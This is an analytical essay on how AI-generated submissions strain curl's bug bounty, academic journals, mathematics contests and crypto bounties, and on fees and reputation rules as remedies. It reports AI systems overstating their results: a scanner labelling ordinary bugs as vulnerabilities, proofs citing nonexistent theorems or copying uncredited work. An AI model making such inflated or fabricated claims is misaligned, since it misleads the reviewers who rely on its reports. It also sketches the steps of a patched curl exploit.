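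A valid rate of 15–16% is close to normal, but it excludes reports of ordinary bugs, which someone also has to fix. These made up 20% of reports over the bounty's first six years and about 43% in the earlier part of 2026. The share of reports that led to a fix, whether for a bug or a vulnerability, rose from 35% to nearly 60%. If 2024 was an average year, its 86 reports led to about 30 fixes. At the pace of spring 2026, a full year would bring 200 to 250 fixes.

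A confirmed vulnerability also takes more work than an ordinary bug. In *The pressure*, Stenberg says he verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch, finds out when the bug first appeared, writes a public advisory explaining it, and corresponds with the reporter and the rest of the team throughout. This work was taking up almost all his days. He already worked about 50 hours a week by choice, but now his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He wrote that knowing the backlog contained unexamined security problems was itself a strain.

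The reports still claimed more vulnerabilities than the security team could confirm. In May someone with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding flaws, scanned curl on the project's behalf. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours' work the team had reduced them to one, of low severity. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Around the same time, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and sent 22 issues. As of Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026, the team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

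curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. In all of 2025 it had published nine, as Stenberg (2025), in *A curl 2025 review*, notes.

### A month with the inbox closed

In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that the HackerOne form would close on 1 July and reopen on 3 August. Nobody would read reports sent by email, and the team would read about any emergency in August. Ordinary bugs and pull requests could still go to GitHub, and customers with a paid support contract would get their usual service.

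*What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers felt relieved within days. They reviewed waiting feature proposals, returned to neglected parts of the code and filled gaps in the documentation, work that the overload had apparently displaced. Several took time off. Stenberg calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while and reports virtually no downside for the people involved.

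The project took a risk, because curl issues its own CVE numbers and organisations that do so must respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. No such case arose. Stenberg received one report at his private address and ignored it. He notes that no company bought a support contract to keep its access during July, and concludes that commercial users weren't worried, though they may equally not have noticed. In August he said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained anything, but that it would surprise him if they had.

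The maintainers expected a flood of reports when the form reopened. At the spring rate, more than 30 should have accumulated while it was closed, and the first arrived within half an hour. But only seven came in that week, about as many as in a busy week in April, and one was a low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg's emails of August 2026. The rate was still fairly low a week later. In the simple queue model, work that a reviewer puts off is still waiting when she comes back, but here much of it seems to have gone away. Perhaps people who found the form closed used their tools on another project, or several had found the same flaw and only one came back to report it. The number of reports may also have been falling already, although other security teams that Stenberg belongs to had seen no real slowdown in July.

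The relief was short. The September release fixed ten more vulnerabilities, and he wrote in an email on 5 September 2026 that the team had to stop assessing reports again a few days before the release. By October he described an avalanche with no end in sight.

### The HTTP/2 flaw

On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that she had found with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in a post entitled *A UAF turned RCE*, called it one of the worst in curl in a long time. It is a use-after-free, an error in which a program gives up a piece of memory but later uses it as though it still held the old contents. An attack would go roughly like this:

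1. The victim uses curl to upload data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, which can carry several transfers on one connection.
2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer while leaving the connection open.
3. curl shuts the transfer down but keeps a stray reference to the record it used to track it. The application then frees that record's memory.
4. During the final clean-up, curl follows the stray reference. It sends the server a request that reveals some of its internal memory addresses, and stores the server's answer in the memory that the record used to occupy.
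5. curl treats part of that answer as the location of a function and runs whatever the attacker has pointed it to.

For this to work, the upload must be about the right size, and the attacker must know the victim's type of processor and predict the memory layout, which varies between systems. A crash is more likely. The team therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical, but it had published only two other high-severity flaws since 2021.

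The report came with a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. The team then shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six and shipped the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report, along with fixes for 21 less serious flaws. If the same report had been ready on 1 July, it would have waited 33 days before anyone opened it. That possible delay gives a more realistic idea of the pause's risk than one quiet July does, but it doesn't make the pause a mistake, since exhausted maintainers also miss things.

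### Small flaws in public

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Someone who isn't sure can still send a report there, and the team will say where it belongs. The rule covers nearly all reports, since the team could quickly place more than 90% of recent submissions below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg says the avalanche of reports was the only reason for the change.

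He doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work by commenting on whether a report is serious, proposing fixes and checking other people's fixes. After curl announced each set of fixes, people with AI tools had been searching them for omissions and for similar mistakes in nearby code. If the fixes are public while the team is still working on them, that search can happen before the release.

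Attackers can read the tracker too, so they will have somewhat longer to exploit a flaw before most people have the corrected version. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but accepts it for flaws that are "not terrible". Several people warned that someone might post a serious flaw publicly by mistake. He considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate what they have found. That fits the reports so far, although a model that rates severity might err in either direction.

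The team has also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Many new reports describe combinations of options that no real application would use, or failures that any developer would notice immediately. The team now treats more of these as plain bugs, so it doesn't have to issue a CVE number or write an advisory for them. It considered treating every low-severity flaw as a plain bug, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and if curl refused a number to a true vulnerability, someone else would issue one.

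### Forty-five findings in one email

At the end of October, a curl maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled the project in Anthropic's scanner. On 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding had a write-up and a reproducer, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg filed the 45 as public issues over several days to avoid overwhelming his colleagues.

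The team confirmed five of the findings as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. In the remaining case, curl's code was right, and the proposed change would have introduced the weakness that the finding warned about. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, concludes that the findings were of high quality but were much too often labelled vulnerabilities.

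| Reports to curl | Vulnerability | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, first six years (520 reports) | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| Reports earlier in 2026 | 15–16% | about 43% | about 41% |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 (45 findings) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The share of reports that describe vulnerabilities has hardly changed across the three groups. Five out of 45 is only two fewer than a rate of 15–16% would give, and curl had just tightened its definition of a vulnerability. The large change is in the other reports, which used to describe no real problem and now describe bugs.

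The scanner's success rate depends on whether one counts all real problems or only vulnerabilities. It found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's dashboard gives for findings checked by outside firms. But it reported all 45 as vulnerabilities, and only 11% were. A user of curl may care mainly about the first figure, because there were 41 faults to fix. The second matters more to the person sorting the queue, because a security claim needs an assessment that an ordinary bug doesn't.

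Most of the findings were problems no user had ever run into. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work through an overlong explanation and write the fix. When Stenberg published his account, eleven of the bugs were still open. He wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Whether to ignore reports made with AI

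Many people have told Stenberg to "ignore the slop". He says they object to AI on ethical and other grounds and don't want AI companies to dictate how curl's volunteers spend their time. There is also a practical case for ignoring it, based largely on curl's own record. Nearly all of curl's flaws are minor, and an open-source project gives no guarantees and has no legal duty to fix anything. In July, the maintainers ignored every report except those from their customers, with no known disaster as a result.

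Stenberg answers in *ignore the slop* that the word "slop" no longer fits the reports curl receives. Made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, apart from occasional cases such as one in August, and the reports that arrive now are usually accurate, though far too long. A flaw is just as dangerous to users if it was found with a tool that others disapprove of. Some of the maintainers also have contracts to provide paid support for curl, with customers who came because of the project's good record.

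The HTTP/2 flaw is the best evidence on his side. If curl had rejected AI-assisted reports in September, a flaw that let an attacker run code would have stayed in the library until someone else found it, and that person might not have reported it. This was one serious flaw among hundreds of reports, and it was difficult to exploit, so it doesn't prove that every report justifies the hours spent on it. But asking whether AI had been involved would not have singled it out, since, according to Stenberg, AI played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl received over several months. A rule against AI would therefore have excluded them all, and the disclosure question of 2025 had already shown the problem with relying on reporters to admit they used it.

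His critics have a point about how much attention a report deserves, and he has partly conceded it in practice. curl has taken a month off, narrowed its definition of a vulnerability and stopped keeping minor flaws secret. These measures limit the time maintainers spend on reports according to severity or the date, and they apply equally to reports written by hand.

### How typical curl is

In April, Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects had seen the same rise in good reports. People from 27 projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python, git and Wireshark. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific. It didn't record how many reports each project received or what share were valid, and maintainers who received few reports had less reason to answer. Still, it is good evidence that the second overload reached many well-known projects at about the same time. QEMU's overloaded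 security inbox fits the pattern.

Commercial bounties may be in a different position from curl, because they still pay for reports and curl no longer does. Ellis's complaint about plausible but wrong reports dates from 2026, but it sounds more like what curl dealt with in 2025. His company, Bugcrowd, earns its money by running bounties and sorting the reports, so it benefits if clients think sorting is hard. But the incentive he describes is real, because a client that offers thousands of dollars for a flaw gives people a reason to send in guesses.

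curl's code is also unusually well tested. Automated tools and paid auditors have been over it for years, and the AI analysers of 2025 had already removed many of the easier bugs before the later scans. That probably explains why Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 findings as low. A project that nobody has scanned is likely to have more serious flaws, and therefore a higher valid rate and more urgent repairs.

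Curl has more people to make those repairs than most open-source projects, which have a single maintainer, according to Stenberg's slides. Curl had seven people on its security team and at least one full-time developer. By the time he wrote about the November scan, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, compared with one in eight across all the projects to which Anthropic reports problems. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that curl copes better than the average project, even though its maintainers say they are close to their limit.

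## Journals and contests that need expert judges

curl's security team could confirm the flaw in the HTTP/2 report within hours by running the attack. A journal editor has no similar test for a paper on how companies organise their research teams. Someone who knows the field has to read it and decide whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the claims are new and important enough to publish. Journals usually ask two or three outside researchers to do this unpaid. To save reviewers' time, an editor first rejects the weakest papers without sending them out, which is called desk rejection.

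### One journal's record

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied the submissions and reviews that *Organization Science*, a prominent management journal, received between January 2021 and February 2026. Their data covered all 6,957 first submissions and the 79% of reviews (10,389) that reviewers had entered as text rather than as a PDF. The researchers make up the journal's AI task force, and the journal published their study as an editorial.

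Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues describe the earlier period as before ChatGPT, but about half of it came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Submissions had begun to climb in those months, so 42% probably understates the rise since the release.

The abstracts also became harder to read. Their average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. Heavily AI-written submissions account for most of the fall. AI-written abstracts contained more jargon and more nouns like "operationalization", though they also hedged less and gave more specifics. Harder prose affects reviewers, who have to work out what a paper claims before they can check it, but a low score doesn't show that the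 research is worse.

Polished prose may even have become a bad sign. Achim cites a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that manuscripts written with AI were less likely to be published when their prose was more sophisticated. The opposite was true of manuscripts that people had written themselves.

### What a detector can tell an editor

To measure AI use, Gartenberg and colleagues ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that scores text from 0% (human) to 100% (AI). For a text as short as an abstract, the score combines an estimate of how likely it is that the author used AI with an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that AI wrote 40% of the words.

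Pangram seems reliable at telling fully human text from fully machine-written text. In an independent test in 2025, the economists Jabarian and Imas found that it flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts, depending on which model wrote them. Those models are now old, and Pangram may miss more text from newer ones. In Gartenberg and colleagues' own data, nearly all the submissions from before ChatGPT scored as human, as they should.

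The detector reveals much less about how an author used AI, and it can't detect AI-written code or analysis. When Gartenberg and colleagues scored the full text of 230 manuscripts, high-scoring abstracts usually belonged to papers with a lot of AI text throughout, but some low-scoring abstracts did too. Their own editorial scored 8.8%, after they used AI to outline sections, find phrasing and write code, then revised it heavily by hand. For these reasons, they report only trends across thousands of texts and draw no conclusions about individual papers.

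The journal's decisions since ChatGPT's release differ clearly by score:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI didn't visibly hurt a paper's chances, but papers that used it heavily fared much worse. The editors probably didn't know which papers AI had written, so they seem to have been reacting to quality. However, when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI score and rejection was no longer statistically significant. The link may therefore partly reflect differences between authors who rely on AI and those who don't, rather than the effect of AI on a paper.

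An editor might still use such a detector for triage. If *Organization Science* had rejected every submission that scored over 70%, it would have saved its editors 329 of their 2,240 desk rejections, or about 15%. It would also have rejected 15 papers that editors later invited for revision. A cut-off at 30% would have saved a third of the desk rejections but rejected 55 of the 485 papers invited for revision, or about 11%. Most weak papers in this period had low AI scores, so even a perfect detector would leave editors with most of the sorting.

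### Editors take on most of the extra work

Editors reject so many AI-written papers before review that reviewers see few of them. At *Organization Science*, only 144 of the 473 highest-scoring papers went out for review. To screen submissions, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60, all of them volunteers. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, or about five a week.

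Editors at a smaller journal, Cyberpsychology, also handled most of the growth in submissions themselves. The journal received 780 submissions in 2025, about 277 (55%) more than in 2024, according to its *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026). Its editors desk-rejected 87% of them and sent 100 to outside reviewers, only seven or eight (8%) more than the year before.

Desk rejection takes much less time than a full review, but the editor usually decides alone and may not be a specialist in the topic. The risk of wrongly rejecting a paper grows as submissions increase, and nobody measures it because rejected papers get no second reading. Rejected papers may also be submitted to another journal, where a different editor has to assess them from scratch. Gartenberg and colleagues could trace few of the papers their journal had rejected. Of the rejected papers with the highest AI scores,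 1.9% had appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest scores, but 1.9% is only about eight papers.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

The increase extends well beyond management research. Many journals use a system called ScholarOne to handle manuscripts. Josh Dahl, who runs it, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that its journals received 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had been getting fewer than 15 a quarter, and 20% at those with more than 1,500.

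Dahl says we would expect this if people were sending quick AI-assisted papers to the journals least able to screen them, but that legitimate growth could also produce it. Some of the gap may also be a statistical effect, because a journal classed as small after one unusually poor quarter tends to recover in the next.

Between 2022 and 2025, desk rejections on ScholarOne rose by 72%, while editorial decisions overall rose by 43%. The number of desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49, which implies that acceptances rose by only about 17%. Either editors have become more selective or the papers have become weaker.

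Gartenberg and colleagues attribute the rise in submissions at their own journal mainly to AI. Submissions with little or no AI text fell after ChatGPT's release, so all the growth was in papers with AI scores above 15%. But some of the researchers behind those papers would have submitted anyway and only changed how they write. Counting papers by AI score can't separate these researchers from those who submitted only because AI made it easy.

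A rough alternative is to subtract the growth expected without AI. Achim quotes an estimate that scientific publications grew by 4–6% a year over much of the twentieth century. The 42% rise in submissions is between periods two years apart, so ordinary growth would explain 8–12%, leaving submissions 26–31% higher than expected. That remainder is an upper estimate of AI's share because it also includes the effects of any other recent change, such as stronger pressure to publish.

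Pressure to publish seems to affect who uses AI. Gartenberg and colleagues identified business schools that had shifted towards a list of prestigious journals after a ranking based on the list appeared in 2005. They matched 48 of these schools with 48 similar ones that hadn't shifted. After ChatGPT, each school in the first group sent the journal about one more paper a year than its match, and almost all of the extra papers contained AI text. The difference shrinks by a third and becomes statistically weak without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

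### Fewer reviewers say yes

Journals were short of willing reviewers before generative AI. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals by Fox and colleagues, in which 56% of invitations led to a completed review in 2003 and 37% in 2015. According to ScholarOne figures in NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), researchers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, so an editor now sends about 4.5 invitations to find one reviewer.

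The total number of accepted invitations probably stayed about the same or rose slightly, because the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same years. But the pool of reviewers grew by 54%, so the average person in it accepted about a third fewer. Searching for reviewers also delays papers. Silverchair, which owns ScholarOne, calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who decline or never answer.

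Many of those who agree to review use AI to help. In Silverchair's survey, 53% of reviewers said they used it for some part of the job. At *Organization Science*, just over 30% of recent reviews contained detectable AI text. The two figures come from different groups, and a reviewer who uses AI only to summarise a paper may leave no trace of it in the review.

Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. Fully AI-written reviews were no longer than human ones, but they scored 2.4 standard deviations lower for readability. They also used more words about theory and fewer about data, each by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Word counts don't measure whether a review is right, but a reviewer would look in the data for many of the errors that make a finding false.

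AI-written reviews made no detectable difference to whether editors rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors very likely ignore these reviews and rely on their own judgement or the other reviews. They didn't test this, and the AI reviews may have recommended the same decisions as the human ones. If editors do ignore AI reviews, the journal has fewer useful reviews than it appears to have.

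### Ten unpublished problems in mathematics

Contests can control their entries in ways that journals can't. For example, in February 2026 Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own mathematical research in *First Proof*. They knew the answers but had never made them public, so no AI model could have learned them. They kept the answers encrypted until 13 February.

People had a week to try the questions with any system they liked and post their results. The organisers enforced no rules on human help and didn't grade the answers, leaving participants to discuss them in an online forum. This made the claims hard to interpret. OpenAI says in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, as chosen by people. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos claimed that AI had solved two problems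 for them, while an audit was still under way. Such reports don't show how often a system fails, or how much of the judging its users did before anyone else saw the answer.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages that another expert had checked. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves between 28 May and 1 June, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. University teams had built the other three, which were harnesses, programs that call commercial models many times and combine the results. The systems produced 39 proofs, and a technical fault prevented the fortieth.

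The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and used animal names to hide which system had written each proof. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June, and two or three of them judged each proof. The organisers completed the grading by 8 June. If all 30 referees worked for both days, the meeting took 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote its ten proofs for $117 in total.

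Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees considered an error minor if they were so sure a specialist could fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction. One proof, about an equation with random noise, took a new approach that impressed the referees.

More computing can save some of the referees' time. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes the harness from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, reports a cost of about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. On the nine problems that both attempted, the harness solved six and ChatGPT four. At a day and a half per proof, referees would spend about 2.3 days for each correct proof from the harness and 3.4 for each from ChatGPT. The harness costs about $500 more in computing per correct proof and saves about one day of an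 expert's time. Nine problems are too few for precise estimates, but the results suggest that it may be worthwhile to make the sender spend more on computing before a person reads anything.

### Why the failed proofs took experts to catch

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI proofs often gave meticulous detail on routine steps and little on the hardest ones. Some appealed to "standard arguments" for a key step, and others cited papers that don't contain the result. A reader who sampled a few pages could easily have seen only the careful parts.

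On a geometry problem from Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's own papers. The theorem doesn't exist. It was essentially the statement the system had to prove, and all three referees noticed. On a probability problem, two systems based their proofs on lemmas they attributed to published work. The referees couldn't find the lemmas there, and they constructed a counterexample to one of them. Even a slightly weaker version of another would settle an open conjecture.

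In First Proof, three systems received passing grades on a problem from Richard Schwartz of Brown University by adapting the proof in one of his published papers. Two of them didn't cite the paper, and one of those two followed parts of it line by line, even using the same labels. The referees said a journal would probably have rejected that proof immediately, but it passed with minor revisions because First Proof's rules put correctness first. Someone who didn't know Schwartz's paper could have checked every step, found the proof correct and credited the system with his ideas.

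Telling whether a result is new can be just as hard. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, didn't know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### Making a wrong answer cost something

In the second batch, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof, while two or three experts had to read it. The organisers changed this for the third batch, whose results they released on 14 October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong proof could now receive a negative score, while a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result scored zero. Thirty experts also marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof that uses others' ideas without credit no longer gets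 a single combined mark.

Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit only when it estimates that its proof is more likely right than wrong, whereas under the old rules it should always submit. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five proofs and got three right.

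Siege left five problems blank, which saved the referees 10 to 15 readings. The penalty may not have caused this, and Humanize got nothing right under the same rules. A penalty also works only if the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong and its developer cares about the score. That is true of a few teams in a public contest, but less so of someone sending a paper or a bug report from a new account.

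### Two papers graded by people who knew the answer

A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, but the quality of an ordinary research paper also depends on many choices about what to test and how. To see how AI handles these choices, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tables a model receives no longer resemble the data it is meant for.

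An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use and separate credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections.

Much of the work would have looked competent at a glance. The agents had surveyed the literature, fixed problems with their rented computers and run hundreds of experiments. They supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented data. The reviewers found the faults in what the agents had chosen to test and what they concluded from it:

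- The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would.
- The persona agent seemed to have picked its main traits by hand, and one of its measures may have been circular.
- Much of the second paper's contribution repeated earlier work, which a reader would notice only by knowing that work.

The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which alternatives the agents had dropped too soon. But someone skimming these papers would also have found reasons to reject them. Both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and both reviewers complained of dense, confusing prose. A future agent could fix the length and the prose without improving the research, and skimming would then reveal fewer flaws.

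The agents could also request AI reviews of their drafts. Across fifteen rounds, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the experts later made. But it listed them among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good one.

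Two rejections are too few to show how often agents fail. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. The detailed logs are more informative, because the same mistakes appeared in both runs and again when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models may also do better, and the team plans further tests with some of them.

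The sample was small because this kind of grading takes an expert several days per paper. Ordinary conference review could cover many more papers but is unreliable, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Because results vary this much, a developer could submit many machine-written papers and announce only the accepted ones.

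## Limiting entries and making submitters prove their claims

A developer who submits many machine-written papers and announces only the accepted ones risks little for a chance of success with each submission, as does someone who sends guesses to a bug bounty. The people who run journals and bounties can make each attempt less attractive, or they can refuse to look at a claim until its sender provides some proof.

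### When a submission is worth sending

Suppose a sender thinks a submission has a chance p of earning a reward R. It costs c to produce, and the project charges a fee F. A sender who cares only about money will submit when

pR > c + F

If a bounty pays $1,000 and an AI-written report costs $1 to produce, the report is worth sending when its chance of success is above 0.1%. A $20 submission fee raises the sender's total cost to $21 and the threshold to 2.1%. A report with a 1% chance of success would then lose $11 on average instead of earning $9.

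That is still a low bar. If every report had exactly a 2.1% chance, reviewers would check about 48 of them for each one that earned a reward. The threshold also falls as the reward rises:

| Reward | Threshold with no fee | With a $20 fee | With a $100 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.21% | 1.01% |
| $100,000 | 0.001% | 0.021% | 0.101% |

A fee that deters most guesses about minor flaws therefore does little to deter guesses about critical ones. To keep the threshold at 2.1% for a $100,000 reward, the project would have to charge about $2,100.

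A fee can turn away honest people because a true report usually earns the reward only if it is also in scope and arrives before anyone else's report of the same flaw. With a $250 reward and a $20 fee, paying is worthwhile only if the chance of a reward is above 8.4%. During the first six years of curl's bounty, 15% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, so a typical reporter from those years would pay. But if there is an even chance that someone else has already reported the flaw, the chance of a reward falls to 7.5%, and the same reporter would not pay. Newcomers are at a further disadvantage because they know less about what a project counts as a vulnerability and may not be able to afford several failed reports before a first success.

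Some users who notice a flaw only want to warn the project, so goodwill is their only reason to pay the fee. A project can avoid losing their reports by charging only people who want to be paid.

### One SOL per report

Firedancer, a program developed by the company Jump Crypto, checks transactions on the Solana blockchain. Between 9 April and 9 May 2026, Jump held a security contest in which 162 researchers sent 809 reports, according to BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt*. The reports contained 127 distinct findings. Nearly half of the valid reports were duplicates, so roughly 250 were valid and at least 550 weren't. At one point 299 reports were waiting.

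In October, Jump began requiring researchers to burn, or permanently destroy, one SOL (a unit of Solana's currency worth about $100) for each report they want considered for a bounty. They lose the money even if the report is a duplicate (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). If the contest had used this rule, the average participant, who sent five reports, would have burned about $500.

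Jump also doubled its rewards until 20 November, to between $2,000 and $200,000, depending on severity. Doubling the lowest reward from $1,000 reduces the chance of success a submitter needs to cover the fee from about 10% to about 5%. The higher rewards compensate honest reporters for the fee, but they also make guessing more attractive. A guess with a one-in-1,000 chance of earning $200,000 is worth $200 on average, about twice the fee. Because Jump made both changes at once, a rise or fall in reports during those weeks won't show the effect of the fee alone.

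Because Jump burns the money, it gains nothing by rejecting a good report, but the fee also doesn't pay for any reviewing. A refundable deposit would cost people with good reports less. If the project in the first example returned the $20 whenever a report was valid, a guesser would still need about a 2.1% chance of being right, while someone who was 90% sure would lose $2 on average instead of $20. The project could also return the deposit for duplicates, so that honest reporters wouldn't lose money when someone else reported the same problem first. Reporters would have to trust the project's verdicts, though they might trust them more if it burned forfeited deposits instead of keeping them.

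The new form also limits each report to 3,000 characters (吳, 2026, *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*), which is around 500 words, or an eighth of the length of the QEMU report that Bennée had to read. The limit probably deters nobody, since a model can shorten its own text, but it helps reviewers find the main claim faster.

### Charging more for bigger claims

A flat fee can reduce the number of submissions, but it doesn't help a journal editor tell ambitious work by strong researchers from imitations of it. Achim shows that, under certain conditions, a fee that rises with a paper's scope can help the editor tell them apart.

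In the earlier example from his model, weak researchers gained 2 by using AI to imitate strong ones. If the journal charges at least 2 more for broad papers than for narrow ones, weak researchers no longer gain from imitation. The extra charge must also stay below what strong researchers gain from writing the broad paper, or they will choose the narrow one too. If they gain 6, any extra charge between 2 and 6 works, as long as neither fee is so high that people stop submitting. Raising both fees by the same amount affects who submits but not which kind of paper they choose, because the difference between the fees stays the same.

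A fee has an advantage over effort because better technology doesn't make the fee any cheaper. In Achim's example with two kinds of researcher, once production is easy enough, a fee on scope leads the editor to review only the strong researchers' work, as she would if she could see quality directly.

To set such a fee, the editor would need a rough idea of how much each group stands to gain. The model also assumes that researchers can pay, but a $2,000 fee may keep out a strong researcher with no grant and hardly deter a weak one at a rich university. Few journals have tried anything like this. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged for submissions, with a median fee of $143, and says that submission fees are typically flat.

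A bounty could apply the same idea by charging more for reports that claim a critical flaw. That would stop the threshold from falling as the reward rises, and give senders a reason not to exaggerate. But some people who find a serious flaw would label it minor to save money, and their reports might then wait longer to be read.

Achim also considers a market in which researchers pay for the reviewer hours that their papers use. Because each researcher bears the full cost of review, the editor no longer has to work out which researchers are strong, and cheaper production raises the total value of research, net of its costs. The journal would have to measure reviewers' time and charge for it. This approach also assumes that researchers value their work according to what it contributes to science, which is doubtful for someone who mainly needs a publication.

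### Smaller rewards for strangers

Cutting the reward deters different people than charging a fee does. GitHub cut its public bounties by at least half from 27 July 2026 (The Hacker News, *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier*, 2026). A high-severity flaw used to earn at least $10,000 and now earns $5,000. If a guess costs $1 to make and has a 1% chance of earning the reward, its expected reward falls from $100 to $50, so it is still well worth sending. A careful researcher might put in a week of work worth $2,000 for a 30% chance. Her expected reward falls from $3,000 to $1,500, which is less than her work is worth, so she stops looking.

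GitHub tries to keep such researchers with an invitation-only tier, which pays $20,000 for a high-severity flaw. Researchers can qualify by reporting one critical vulnerability, two high, four medium or seven low, so a newcomer's first good report may be worth more than its bounty. GitHub (2026) also introduced a new entry rule for the public programme to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports. The rule sets a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score based on how well a person's earlier reports turned out. People below the minimum get up to four initial submissions.

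Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, went further after it received more low-quality reports over the 2025 holidays than its security team could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) set a minimum Signal of 1.0. Since 19 February, researchers with no record have been unable to report through HackerOne and must contact the security team on the messaging service Slack instead. This takes a little time, which matters more to someone with hundreds of guesses to submit than to someone with one flaw to report.

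Both rules put newcomers at a disadvantage, as reputation did on Freelancer.com. GitHub lets newcomers submit trial reports, but Node.js leaves them to build a record on other projects, which would be impossible if every project did the same.

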